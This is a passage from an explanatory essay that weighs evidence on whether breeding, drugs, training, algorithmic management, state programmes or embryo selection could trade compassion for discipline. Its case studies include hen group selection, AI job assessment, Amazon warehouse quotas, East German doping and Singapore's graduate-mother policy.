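Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects, so their review shows how selection can cause harm but not how often it is harmless. One gene may influence several traits, or two genes may sit so close together on a chromosome that animals usually inherit both. An animal also has limited energy, and what it uses for growth or milk is not available for fighting disease. A later review, *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield*, explains that better feeding can postpone this conflict until energy runs short again. Nobody has found a comparable resource that perseverance and kindness both use up, though the nearest equivalent in people is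 time.

Dairy cows became less fertile as breeders pushed up milk yields, according to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural information service. Around 2000, breeders corrected some of the damage by starting to give much more weight to health and reproduction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed the same remedy for AI systems, adding a neglected attribute to the objective. It works only for traits that somebody can record, and compassion is much harder to record than calving dates.

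An experiment with hens shows that results can depend heavily on whether breeders judge individuals or groups. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, often fatally. Muir (1996), in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, housed each family in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on its results. In the second generation, 68% of the hens died within a year. By the sixth, the figure was 8.8%, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen more than doubled, largely because more hens survived to lay.

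Muir compared the new line with unselected hens, though people often retell the experiment as a contest between the best cages and the best individual layers. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, came closer to that contest by testing the new line alongside a commercial strain. Far more of the commercial hens died from pecking. Muir made the direct comparison in a quail experiment published in 2005. He bred one line by each bird's own weight and another by a measure that also counted the bird's effect on its cage-mates. Only the second line got heavier.

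The reason is that a bird can do well at its neighbours' expense. A hen that drives others from the feeder may lay more eggs herself while the cage as a whole lays fewer, so breeders would favour her only if they counted eggs per hen rather than per cage. Similarly, a salesman can top an individual ranking by taking his colleagues' customers, but that won't raise his team's total. Whether selection for output favours aggression or restraint can therefore depend on whether output is measured by individual or by group, even when nobody measures temperament. The hens in a family cage are sisters, though, whereas colleagues are rarely related, and a team bonus works through incentives rather than heredity. It also encourages consideration only within the team, much as soldiers can care deeply about their comrades and not at all about a villager.

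Today's egg producers have moved partly in this direction. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* describes how breeding companies place groups of related hens on different farms and record their survival, egg production and temperament. A breeder quoted in the article warns that hens that do well on one behavioural trait do not necessarily do well on another.

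### Currents and pills

Drugs and devices don't act through inheritance, so a positive genetic correlation doesn't prevent their side effects. Harari worried that a helmet that sharpened attention by electrical stimulation might also reduce empathy. The best-known experiment on the drawbacks of such stimulation found a trade-off between two kinds of numerical skill, rather than between attention and empathy.

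In *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement* (2013), Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh taught healthy adults a new set of number symbols over six days. During training, one group received a weak electric current over the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the head that is important for handling quantities. Another received it over the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that supports planning and control. A third group received a sham treatment.

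The researchers tested how quickly people learned the symbols and how automatic their knowledge became. In a typical test of automaticity, a person sees two symbols and has to pick the one printed larger, ignoring the numbers they stand for. If she has absorbed their meaning, she will be slower when the larger symbol stands for the smaller number. Parietal stimulation helped people learn but made their knowledge less automatic, while prefrontal stimulation did the reverse.

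In this case, one ability improved while another got worse. But the groups were very small, and nobody measured compassion. Both abilities are part of the intelligence that Harari expects organisations to strengthen.

Related studies have given mixed results. *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence* (2010), an earlier experiment by Cohen Kadosh and colleagues, found that current in one direction improved learning, while people given current in the opposite direction learned less well than those given sham treatment. A 2022 review, *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, notes that the improvement was still present six months later. Amar Sarkar, Ann Dowker and Cohen Kadosh (2014) stimulated the prefrontal cortex of people doing simple arithmetic. Those who were anxious about mathematics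 became faster and the others slower, while both groups got worse at ignoring distractions. But *Low to No Effect* (2018) found that another form of parietal stimulation, which delivers a randomly varying current, did not improve two-digit addition, and suggests that stimulation may work better while people are learning than while they are using what they know. No one appears to have repeated the 2013 experiment directly, so its trade-off remains a plausible finding from one laboratory.

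The evidence on pills is somewhat better. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil on 40 healthy adults. Air forces have given the last two to pilots. Each participant tried every drug and a placebo on different days, and worked on "knapsack" problems, in which a person must choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Taking the most valuable items first often fails, because one heavy item can leave no room for two lighter ones that are worth more together.

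On the drugs, people spent longer on each problem and tried more moves, but their moves were more random and each achieved less. They found the best solution about as often as on the placebo, roughly half the time, but the average value of what they packed fell. People who had been better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the weaker ones improved relative to them.

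An employer who measured time at the desk and activity on the screen would have judged the drugs a success, because they increased effort, the visible part of discipline. But they lowered the quality of the work. A company therefore has a selfish reason not to hand them out, at least to its ablest staff. Knapsack problems are only one kind of work, however, and a guard who has to stay awake all night may gain more from the drugs than a planner does.

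Other research suggests a trade-off closer to the one Harari described. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* (2025) reports that methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. A company with a lot of dull work might value that more than any gain in intelligence. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) concludes that modafinil consistently improves attention but may impair creative and flexible thinking, which are part of openness. A firm that gave its designers modafinil could therefore get longer hours from them but less creative designs.

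The most direct test for compassion comes from Yasmin Schmid and colleagues (2014), who gave 30 healthy people methylphenidate, MDMA (ecstasy) and a placebo on separate occasions. Methylphenidate did not change how much the participants felt for people in emotional pictures, how well they understood other people's thoughts, or how they judged moral dilemmas. MDMA increased their emotional response to people in happy situations. The study used single doses, so it can't show what years of daily use might do, and looking at pictures didn't require participants to do anything for anyone. But the results don't support the idea that a drug that keeps people's attention on a task must dull their feeling for others.

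### Competition for time and attention

Training can put discipline and compassion in conflict even when no gene or drug does. The correlation that people show, r_P, has an inherited part and an environmental part. Rauw and colleagues write it as:

r_P = h_X · h_Y · r_G + e_X · e_Y · r_E

Here r_E is the environmental correlation, which comes from differences in how individuals live, and e for each trait is the square root of one minus its heritability. At a military academy, for example, the most heavily drilled cadets might have the least time for friends and family. With both heritabilities at 0.4 and a genetic correlation of +0.2, the inherited part is 0.4 × 0.2, or +0.08. If the drill makes r_E −0.4, the environmental part is 0.6 × −0.4, or −0.24. The more disciplined cadets would then tend to be slightly less compassionate, with a correlation of −0.16, even though the genetic correlation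 is positive. A different timetable might remove the conflict without any genetic change.

People can become less helpful within minutes when they are short of time. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Help was offered by 63% of those who had time to spare, but only 10% of those who thought they were late. The researchers assigned the hurry at random, so the late students were presumably no less compassionate than the others. Many employers put their staff in the same hurry every day, and an observer who saw only how the staff behaved might conclude that these employers hire callous people.

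It is harder to establish whether years of hurry reduce compassion itself. Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues (2009) followed American medical students and found that their scores on an empathy questionnaire held steady for two years, then fell in the third, when the students started working full-time with patients. Jerry Colliver and colleagues (2010) replied that the declines in studies of this kind were very small and that many students had not answered the questionnaires. Even if empathy did fall, exhaustion is only one possible cause. Students also see their first deaths that year and copy senior doctors who may be brusque.

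Training in attention alone does not seem to reduce compassion. Anne Böckler and colleagues (2018) studied participants in a nine-month programme of mental exercises in Germany, using tests of generosity with real money. Participants were about as generous after three months of practice in attention and body awareness as they had been before, and three months of practice in compassion and gratitude made them more generous. However, they were volunteers with ordinary lives, who could still be kind to their families after the day's exercises.

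Soldiers in training have less of that freedom, and the human evidence that best supports Harari comes from them. Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2012) followed young German men who were required by law to serve after leaving school, either in the armed forces or in civilian jobs, often in hospitals and nursing homes. Those who chose military service were already less agreeable and less open at school. After their service, the gap in agreeableness was wider than their earlier scores could explain, and it remained five years later, when the men were students or had civilian jobs.

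The researchers could not assign men to the army or to care work, so some unmeasured difference between the groups may have produced the result. The army also may not have made anyone harsher, because the recruits were compared with men who had spent months looking after the sick and the old. Young adults usually become more agreeable as they grow up, and care work may have sped this up. If so, the recruits missed a chance to practise kindness at an age when practice has lasting effects.

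## How people change when machines judge their work

Harari's argument also depends on organisations being able to shape people. Drill takes months and drugs have had mixed results, but people already adapt to what they believe an organisation rewards, which requires little from the organisation. Software now assesses job applicants, times warehouse workers and monitors phone calls, so researchers have begun to study how people behave when they think a machine is judging them.

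### What applicants think an AI wants

People tend to describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reported this effect from 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. The researchers told some of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and told the others that a person would. On seven-point scales, people who expected the AI scored 6.00 for an analytical approach, such as working things out logically, compared with 5.59 for the others, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. People who expected the AI also scored lower for an intuitive approach, such as going by what felt good, at 4.20 compared with 4.82.

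Neither group knew what the task was or how anyone would mark it, so they could rely only on their general beliefs about machines. Most thought an AI would give more weight to analytical qualities than a human assessor would, and the more strongly they believed this, the more analytical they said they were.

The effect also appeared in real applications, though it was weaker. The researchers advertised for an event planner on Upwork, a freelancing website, and received 278 usable applications. Freelancers who expected an AI assessor rated themselves about a quarter of a standard deviation more analytical. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, so other differences may have contributed. In an experiment with 1,166 people from a representative American sample, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations. It was stronger among younger people but depended little on how much someone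 knew about AI.

In four further experiments, people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. They were competing for places in a research pool, so they had a reason to rank carefully. The table gives the median total of the ranks people gave the four analytical attributes. The total is 10 if someone puts these attributes in the top four places and 26 if they put them in the bottom four, so a lower total means they described themselves as more analytical.

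| What the experiment added | Human assessor | AI assessor | AI assessor with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 16 | – |
| People considered how their expectations of the AI might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| People wrote down why an AI might attend to emotion and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| A human would make the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

The effect disappeared when people questioned their expectations, and it reversed slightly when they thought the AI could deal with feelings. The researchers changed only what people thought about the assessor, which is strong evidence that a belief about AI caused the effect. Adding a human decision-maker halved it, which matters because many employers use AI for early screening and leave the final choice to a person.

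Small shifts in self-description could still change who gets a job. In another experiment, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. At the first sitting, people rated themselves as more analytical if they expected a human to assess them, and more analytical still if they expected an AI. The average score was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI. Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer who accepts only applicants with scores above 6. They calculated that 27% of all participants would pass if an AI assessed them but fail if a human did. However, some people's scores would have crossed 6 on a second attempt anyway. An employer who took the ten highest scores would also see less change, because a shift that everyone makes doesn't alter the ranking.

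None of these studies measured character. A woman who ranks "analytical" first when applying to work in a hospice may still sit with dying patients exactly as she always has. In the University of St.Gallen's press release about the research, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis went much further and said that in becoming what AI seems to favour, "our humanity is lost". The release treats the long-term effect on intuition and emotional intelligence as an open question.

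In an exploratory result that comes closer to Harari's list, people who expected an AI assessor also presented themselves as less creative and less attentive to ethical and social considerations. But they claimed to put in less effort too, whereas an applicant trying to seem disciplined would claim to put in more.

### Effort and honesty

An experiment with a real task also suggests that AI judges don't make people more disciplined. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures. They told about half the people that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and told the rest that a graduate student would. In both groups, captions in the top 30% for a picture earned a dollar.

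| | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |

People with an AI judge wrote more in less time and pasted text twice as often, which suggests they got more outside help, perhaps from AI tools. Among captions of the same length, theirs scored 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower, whether people or ChatGPT graded them. Pasting did not explain the lower scores, because graders tended to like pasted captions.

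It is less clear which group did better overall. Human graders gave slightly higher marks to the group with an AI judge, mainly because they liked long captions, while ChatGPT gave that group lower marks. People with a human judge said a high score would please them more, apart from the money, and Almog and colleagues think this may be why they took more care. Employers may still choose AI judges because they are cheaper. ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, while three graduate students cost $6,480.

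Some applicants also become less honest. *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Akshat Lakhiwal and colleagues, found across eight studies that applicants felt more stress and made more deceptive claims about themselves when AI evaluated them. The AI scores did not separate honest applicants from dishonest ones. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, human evaluators generally gave lower ratings to applicants who embellished, but evaluators who could see the AI's scores relied on them and discounted their own judgement.

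Yang, Zhang and Xie, in *The Impact of AI Interviews on Candidates' Deceptive Impression Management*, suggest that guilt affects how willing candidates are to deceive an interviewer. In their experiment, 200 people responded to an imagined interview, and those facing an AI felt less guilty about deceiving it and were more willing to do it. Most people feel worse about lying to a person than about typing a false answer into a form, so the result doesn't mean that the participants' consciences had weakened.

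Applicants don't always try to look cold and logical, either. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) drew on interviews with job seekers and Reddit discussions of AI interviews. Many people described using keywords on purpose, and one had "smiled like a maniac". The discussions were about interview tricks, so they probably attracted people who use them. But someone who forces a smile for a camera evidently thinks the machine rewards warmth, or at least the appearance of it.

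How people respond also depends on the system's design. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024) reports that, depending on their design, recorded video interviews could increase or decrease both honest and deceptive self-presentation.

### Software that assigns, times and scores work

Software may manage a worker for years, whereas an interview lasts an hour at most. Algorithmic management means using software to do all or part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, timing them or scoring the results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 middle managers whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool for this. Its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a 2025 report on the survey. In the United States 90% of managers said yes, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and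 40% in Japan.

These figures include programs that only record working hours, with or without AI, so the practice is less advanced than they suggest. In the four European countries, 67% of firms had tools that monitor workers, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them by setting targets, rewarding or punishing performance, or keeping a leaderboard. In Japan, 11% of firms had evaluation tools, compared with about 90% in the United States. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good work and 14% used it to punish bad work.

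Among managers whose firms used the tools, 27% thought that workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. When asked how the tools had changed their own jobs, 60% said they needed more analytical skill, and 32% said they needed more social skill, including empathy. So some managers find that when software takes over part of their work, the rest requires more sensitivity.

Amazon's American warehouses are the best-documented case. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which deals with labour and which Senator Bernie Sanders then chaired, draws on accounts sent in by nearly 500 workers and interviews with 135 people. Workers described hourly rates that varied by job and building. In one packing job the rate was 600 items an hour, or one every six seconds. One worker's screen showed that she had packed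 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked eighth out of 63. Workers who fell behind received automated warnings that could lead to dismissal.

Some workstations also had a timer that restarted whenever the worker scanned an item. One man had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including time he spent stretching, going to the toilet or talking to a colleague. If he stopped to comfort someone who was crying and two minutes passed between scans, he would be 107 seconds over his allowance. Working at 12 seconds an item, he would gain back one second each time and need about 21 minutes to recover. He would have to work faster to make up for being kind, even though Amazon has not forbidden it. Workers also told the committee that they skipped safety steps, such as asking a teammate to help with a heavy item, to keep up.

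The committee's staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also found that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers at other companies' warehouses. The two comparisons differ because Amazon is large enough to raise the industry average.

The most serious evidence came from Amazon's own research. In 2020 the company began a study called Project Soteria. Its researchers found that two temporary pandemic policies, a pause in discipline for slow work and more time off, both reduced the risk of injury. They asked Amazon to keep the policies, but senior leaders refused, citing the effect on productivity and on-time delivery. Another internal team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift a worker picking items could repeat the same movements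 before the risk of back injury rose. Amazon did not adopt the limit.

Amazon called the report selective and wrong. It said its rate of recordable injuries had fallen by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day by 75%, while deliveries had become faster. It attributed the speed to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing workers. Its economists had judged Soteria's methods flawed, and it said the Elderwand pilot had shown that the intervention was ineffective. It also pointed to a case in Washington state in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state regulator had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous and threw out its citations. The decision was upheld on appeal.

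Amazon's reply weakens the claim that faster delivery necessarily means more injuries. It doesn't settle whether a slower pace would have reduced injuries further, which is the question Soteria investigated. The workers who contacted the committee were not a random sample, but Amazon could have answered some of their claims with its own records. The committee's staff say it handed over only 285 documents in 18 months.

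Amazon also said it bases its expectations on what each site's team achieves. That keeps targets within reach, but it could also raise them. If frightened workers speed up to avoid ranking near the bottom, the team's results improve, and next month's standard may be higher.

The dispute over Soteria also shows how adaptation can lead to selection. According to the committee's staff, a second Amazon team suggested that the injuries came from workers' "frailty" rather than from the pace. A company that believed this would have a reason to look for sturdier workers instead of slowing the work down. But the case is mainly about speed and physical strain, and nobody measured whether the workers became less compassionate.

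### Whether the habits last

For people's adapted conduct to support Harari's conclusion, it would have to continue after their work shift ends. One study suggests that new behaviour can persist for at least a short time, though in that study the behaviour was insisting on fairness. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) asked people to play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People who knew that their choices would train an AI refused unfair offers more often, and they continued to do so after the training had ended.

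Research over longer periods shows that jobs can change people. Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler (1982) used interviews with American men in 1964 and 1974. Men whose work was simple, routine and closely supervised became less flexible and more conformist in their thinking, while men who could use their own judgement changed in the opposite direction. This is the best evidence that tightly managed work could make people obedient, which is half of Harari's idea of a disciplined person. Conformists may also choose routine work, so Kohn and Schooler had to use a statistical model to separate the two effects.

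Brent Roberts, Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt (2003) followed more than 900 young New Zealanders from age 18 to 26 and found that work mostly strengthened the traits that had led people into their jobs. A company that hires competitive people and then ranks them every week may therefore make them more competitive. It is less likely to make a gentle employee ruthless, and she is also more likely to leave.

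Some of the discipline that people learn at work appears to depend on having a job. Jule Specht, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2011) followed nearly 15,000 Germans for four years. People who started their first job became more conscientious than others of their age, and people who retired became less so. Such changes are usually small. Five years after military service, young German men still had not made up the agreeableness they failed to gain during it, but the army had controlled their whole day, while Amazon controls only its workers' shifts.

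Close control may also damage the discipline employers want. Chia-Huei Wu, Mark Griffin and Sharon Parker (2015) studied Australian employees over several years and found that people with more autonomy at work came to feel more in control of their lives. If losing autonomy has the opposite effect, a worker who can't influence her pace may become more fatalistic, which in Bowles and colleagues' model would make her harder to motivate.

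None of these longer studies covered algorithmic management, and none measured compassion on its own. Ten years of being timed at work could plausibly make someone less inclined to stop to help a colleague, even at the weekend, but no one seems to have followed workers for long enough to find out. For now, value capture is a better-supported worry than a general loss of feeling, since people can adopt a number as their own goal without becoming less kind to their families.

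### Machines that score empathy

Applicants who expect an AI to ignore feelings may be out of date. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied 3,296 people applying for real technology jobs in the United States. Many recorded answers to interview questions, which professional recruiters and a widely used AI tool graded. The tool scored communication, dependability and composure and, for some jobs, how applicants built relationships. One question was about a time when the applicant did the right thing although there were easier options.

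The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would be in a new or more senior job a year later. Avery and colleagues think this is because the tool detects soft skills that people miss. Recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day, and a strong or weak first answer influenced how they marked the rest. But getting a job is not evidence of compassion, and the tool scored only transcripts, so an applicant who told a good story about staying late with a frightened customer would score well even if it never happened.

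The study also suggests that AI grading discouraged people less than having to record an interview did. Only 40% of those asked to record an interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live one. Among people asked to record, telling them that an AI rather than a person would do the grading reduced completion by only three percentage points, which could have been chance. In a separate experiment with imagined invitations, people thought recorded interviews less fair than live ones and expected to face more competition, which may help explain the lower completion rate.

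Machines can also coach people to show feeling, as the customer-support system in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study did. *Changes in Emotional and Vocal Expression in Job Interview Simulations* describes a chatbot that gives university students interview practice and feedback. The chatbot's designers intend it only for teaching, partly because the European Union bans AI systems that infer emotions at work. Such practice would teach people to show warmth, as the flight attendants' training did, and some might come to feel it.

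An easier remedy is to tell applicants what the AI will assess. Lakhiwal's team told one group that the AI would analyse their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and certain keywords, and would rate them on teamwork, job skills, work style and personality. These applicants were about as honest as those who expected a human evaluator. This is surprising, because applicants could also use a list of criteria to cheat. The researchers think people exaggerate less when they no longer have to guess how the AI will judge them.

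Telling people their scores is riskier than telling them the criteria. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who learned an algorithm's assessment of them moved their behaviour towards it, even when it was wrong. A nurse who learns that software has rated her efficient but cold might start to act that way. She might also grow warmer if she learned it had rated her good with patients, provided her agency stopped ranking her by visits per hour.

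## State programmes and parents' choices

Employees can usually drop a habit they learned at work when they leave the job. An organisation that wants to change people for longer has to alter their bodies or influence who is born. East Germany secretly drugged young athletes from the 1960s until the state collapsed. Singapore's government tried to influence which women had children, but abandoned the most disputed measures within about a year and a half.

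### East Germany's doping plan

East Germany had only 17 million people, and its leaders saw sport as a fast and cheap way to win prestige abroad. In *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes*, Franke and Berendonk (1997) pieced together the government's doping of athletes from more than 150 documents, including secret doctoral theses and reports that sports doctors wrote for the Stasi, the secret police.

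Doctors began giving anabolic steroids, synthetic relatives of testosterone, to male athletes in 1966 and to women by 1968. The usual drug was Oral-Turinabol, a pill made by a state-owned company. It helped women most. One shot-putter had trained for almost 14 years before she first took it, and after 11 weeks on two pills a day she was throwing about two metres further. When random drug testing outside competitions began in 1989, women's results in throwing events fell around the world.

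In October 1974 a commission of East Germany's ruling party made doping a regular part of training and an official state secret. The research behind it became known as State Plan 14.25. From then on, more than 2,000 athletes a year took the drugs while preparing for international competitions. *Staatsdoping im DDR-Leistungssport* (Spitzer and Bley, 2026) estimates that up to 15,000 athletes were doped in all, most of them minors.

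The drugs were the last stage of a longer process. From 1973 East German officials tested nearly every child in the country and assigned the promising ones to a sport by their build, regardless of what the children liked. Many went to boarding schools, where they trained for up to 30 hours a week. The party funded sports that won many medals for their cost and cut off others, which ended hundreds of careers. It judged selection, training and drugs alike by the medals they produced.

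Coaches told young athletes that the pills were vitamins, watched them swallow them and forbade them to tell their parents. A drug-testing laboratory accredited by the International Olympic Committee tested athletes before they travelled, and officials kept home anyone who would fail. When the committee introduced a test that compared testosterone with a related hormone, epitestosterone, doctors injected some athletes with both to keep the ratio normal. After one shot-putter tested positive in 1977, no international laboratory caught another East German athlete using steroids.

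Officials also wanted to change athletes' temperament. In 1979 they began giving the women's gymnastics team, including many minors, mestanolone, a steroid that nobody had approved for human use. They believed it made athletes usefully aggressive and able to bear more training without gaining much weight. This is much closer to Harari's warning than doping athletes to throw farther, although the officials wanted fighting spirit in competition, and no one recorded how the gymnasts treated other people.

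The doctors did record physical damage. Girls' voices deepened permanently, some women developed ovarian cysts, and several athletes had severe liver disease. If a woman became pregnant while taking steroids, officials ordered an abortion. According to Spitzer and Bley, 75% of former athletes in one set of medical assessments had osteoarthritis, compared with about 29% of Germans in their fifties. In a recent study of athletes who had been doped as minors, 98% had suffered from a mental disorder at some point. Ill people are more likely to come forward, so these figures probably exaggerate the harm to the average athlete. The effects of the drugs are also hard to separate from those of the training and the coaches. In another study, 56% of former athletes reported emotional abuse by their coaches and 23% reported sexual violence.

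Counsellors who work with former athletes find that many distrust other people and struggle with close relationships, because adults they relied on deceived them. Trust is part of agreeableness, so this is some evidence that a state programme can do lasting damage to people's sensitivity. The deception seems more likely than the hormones to have caused this damage.

German prosecutors charged 67 people over the doping of East German athletes from 1998 onwards. Courts convicted 49 of them and gave 17 suspended prison sentences. The government paid 1,643 athletes €10,500 each in two rounds that ended in 2019. Germany's highest administrative court ruled in March 2024 that athletes could not claim under a law for victims of East German injustice, because the doping was neither political persecution nor an arbitrary act against an individual. Parliament called for further support in January 2025,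 but the government had not provided it by the following spring.

### Singapore's Graduate Mothers' Scheme

Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, believed that children inherit most of their intelligence. He saw in the 1980 census that educated women were staying single or having at most two children, while less educated women had more. Here's the News (2009), a Singaporean blog, reports that he called this "lop-sided procreation".

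In January 1984 his government set up a matchmaking service for graduates who worked in the public sector, according to the women's organisation AWARE's own history (2010). It then gave graduate mothers who had a third child priority in getting their children into good primary schools. The New Paper (2015) also lists tax rebates and housing priority among the benefits. The government offered poorer women with little schooling a cash grant if they agreed to be sterilised after one or two children.

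Even on Lee's assumptions, the scheme could have done very little. The national average IQ would have risen by about 0.04 of a point if graduates made up 5% of mothers, their children scored eight points higher on average than other children, and the scheme persuaded them to have a tenth more children. A degree was also a poor proxy for inherited ability, because many clever women of that generation had never had the chance to study.

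Many Singaporeans were furious, including graduate women the scheme was supposed to help. In the election that December, the ruling People's Action Party lost almost 13 percentage points of its vote share, though it still won 77 of the 79 seats. According to Singapore: The Improbable Nation, a history website, the government withdrew the school priority and the sterilisation payments within months but kept the matchmaking service. Lee did not change his mind, and in 1986 he told a rally that his policies were producing "more and better babies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Singapore Tries to Help Its Educated Women Trade Spinsterhood for Motherhood*.

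Other policies probably also contributed to the lost votes. *Here's the News* describes a party review which found that the government had introduced one unpopular policy after another in an election year.

### Why one programme lasted and the other did not

A programme that works through people's choices is much easier to oppose than one that secretly acts on their bodies, because people have to know about it for it to work. Singapore had to announce its scheme so that mothers could respond to the incentive, whereas East Germany could drug girls without telling them or their parents.

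Secrecy was only part of the reason the doping continued. West German newspapers wrote about it in the 1970s, and one young athlete fled to the West with her "vitamin pills", which a laboratory identified as Oral-Turinabol. International sports officials did nothing. East Germans had no free press to pursue the story and could not vote the party out. Singapore's voters had no realistic chance of removing their government either, but they could at least frighten it.

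The timing of the gains and losses also mattered. Steroids improved results within weeks, and coaches and athletes shared in rewards such as higher pay and foreign travel. Some wanted more than their official dose, so a black market developed. Athletes who refused could lose a lot. One sprinter who wanted to stop learned that she would lose her place at school, and she graduated only because a senior doctor took pity on her and arranged an exception. In Singapore, most parents could see at once that their own children would get lower priority for a good school, while any benefit to the country was at least 20 years away.

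These cases partly support the premise that organisations will have the means to shape people. A state that controlled the schools, the doctors and the news permanently changed the bodies of thousands of people, but neither government found a reliable way to produce a particular character.

### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection gives parents some of the influence over heredity that Lee wanted for the state. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one or more of the resulting embryos to the womb. A company can analyse a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score for a trait. It counts the embryo's copies of each genetic variant linked to the trait, multiplies each count by a weight from earlier studies, and adds up the results. A score may use a million variants, each with a tiny weight.

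Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, asked how much parents would gain by choosing the embryo with the highest score instead of an average one. Their model implies this formula:

expected gain = σ × r × d ÷ √2

- σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ.
- r is the correlation between the score and the trait. If a score explains 4% of the differences between people, r is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2.
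- d is how far the highest of several random draws usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.
- Dividing by √2 allows for the fact that one couple's embryos differ less from one another than unrelated people do.

The best genetic score for intelligence at the time explained about 4.3% of the differences between people. With five embryos, a typical number for one IVF round, the expected gain is about 2.5 IQ points (15 × 0.207 × 1.16 ÷ 1.41). Karavani and colleagues found a gain of about 3 points in simulations with ten embryos. Even 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. Better scores help more, since a score that explains four times as much doubles the gain.

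That improvement has more or less happened. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics launched a score that, by its own account, explains about 19% of the differences in intelligence between siblings. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company advertised a gain of 14 IQ points. This was the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who don't use a score would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the relevant gain is half as large:

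| Score for intelligence | Differences explained | Best of five embryos | Best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.3% | about 2.5 points | about 3 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | about 19% | about 5 points | about 7 points |

Applying the formula to the 19% figure gives the same results, so the company's arithmetic is sound. The figure itself is less certain, because it includes a correction for the short and unreliable test that volunteers took. If repeat results on that test correlate at about 0.6, leaving out the correction would reduce the gain from ten embryos to about 5.5 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis from The Infinitesimal, put the maximum gain from such a score with ten embryos at about 6 points. Nucleus tested its score on people of European ancestry, and such scores usually work less well for people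 of other ancestries.

An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average intelligence who use a fairly good genetic score to choose from ten embryos. Their child's expected IQ would be 106, but the likely range would be 88 to 125, and the child would have about a one in four chance of being below average. The researchers also looked at height in real families with about ten adult children each. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written for the public, explains that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

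### Why personality is harder to predict

Companies know much less about an embryo's future character than about its future intelligence. In results announced in September 2026, an international consortium estimated that common genetic variants account for roughly 5% to 9% of the differences in each of the Big Five traits, or 10% to 16% after correcting for unreliable measurement. Even a perfect score built from those variants would therefore predict personality less well than Nucleus's score is supposed to predict intelligence, and real scores are far from perfect.

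Part of the problem is that personality is harder to measure than intelligence. Intelligence tests have right answers, whereas most personality data come from brief self-ratings. A man who calls himself considerate may be comparing himself with less considerate brothers. Researchers can also improve genetic scores for intelligence by adding data on school results, but no equally good record of kindness exists. Some of the inherited influence on personality may also come from rare variants or combinations of genes, which a score that only adds up common variants will miss.

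Suppose a company sold a score that explained 2% of the differences in agreeableness. Parents who used it to choose from five embryos could expect a child more agreeable than about 55% of people, instead of 50%. Selecting for discipline would have about as little effect. Of the qualities that Harari expects organisations to favour, intelligence is the only one that parents can so far select for with much effect.

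### What parents want and what companies sell

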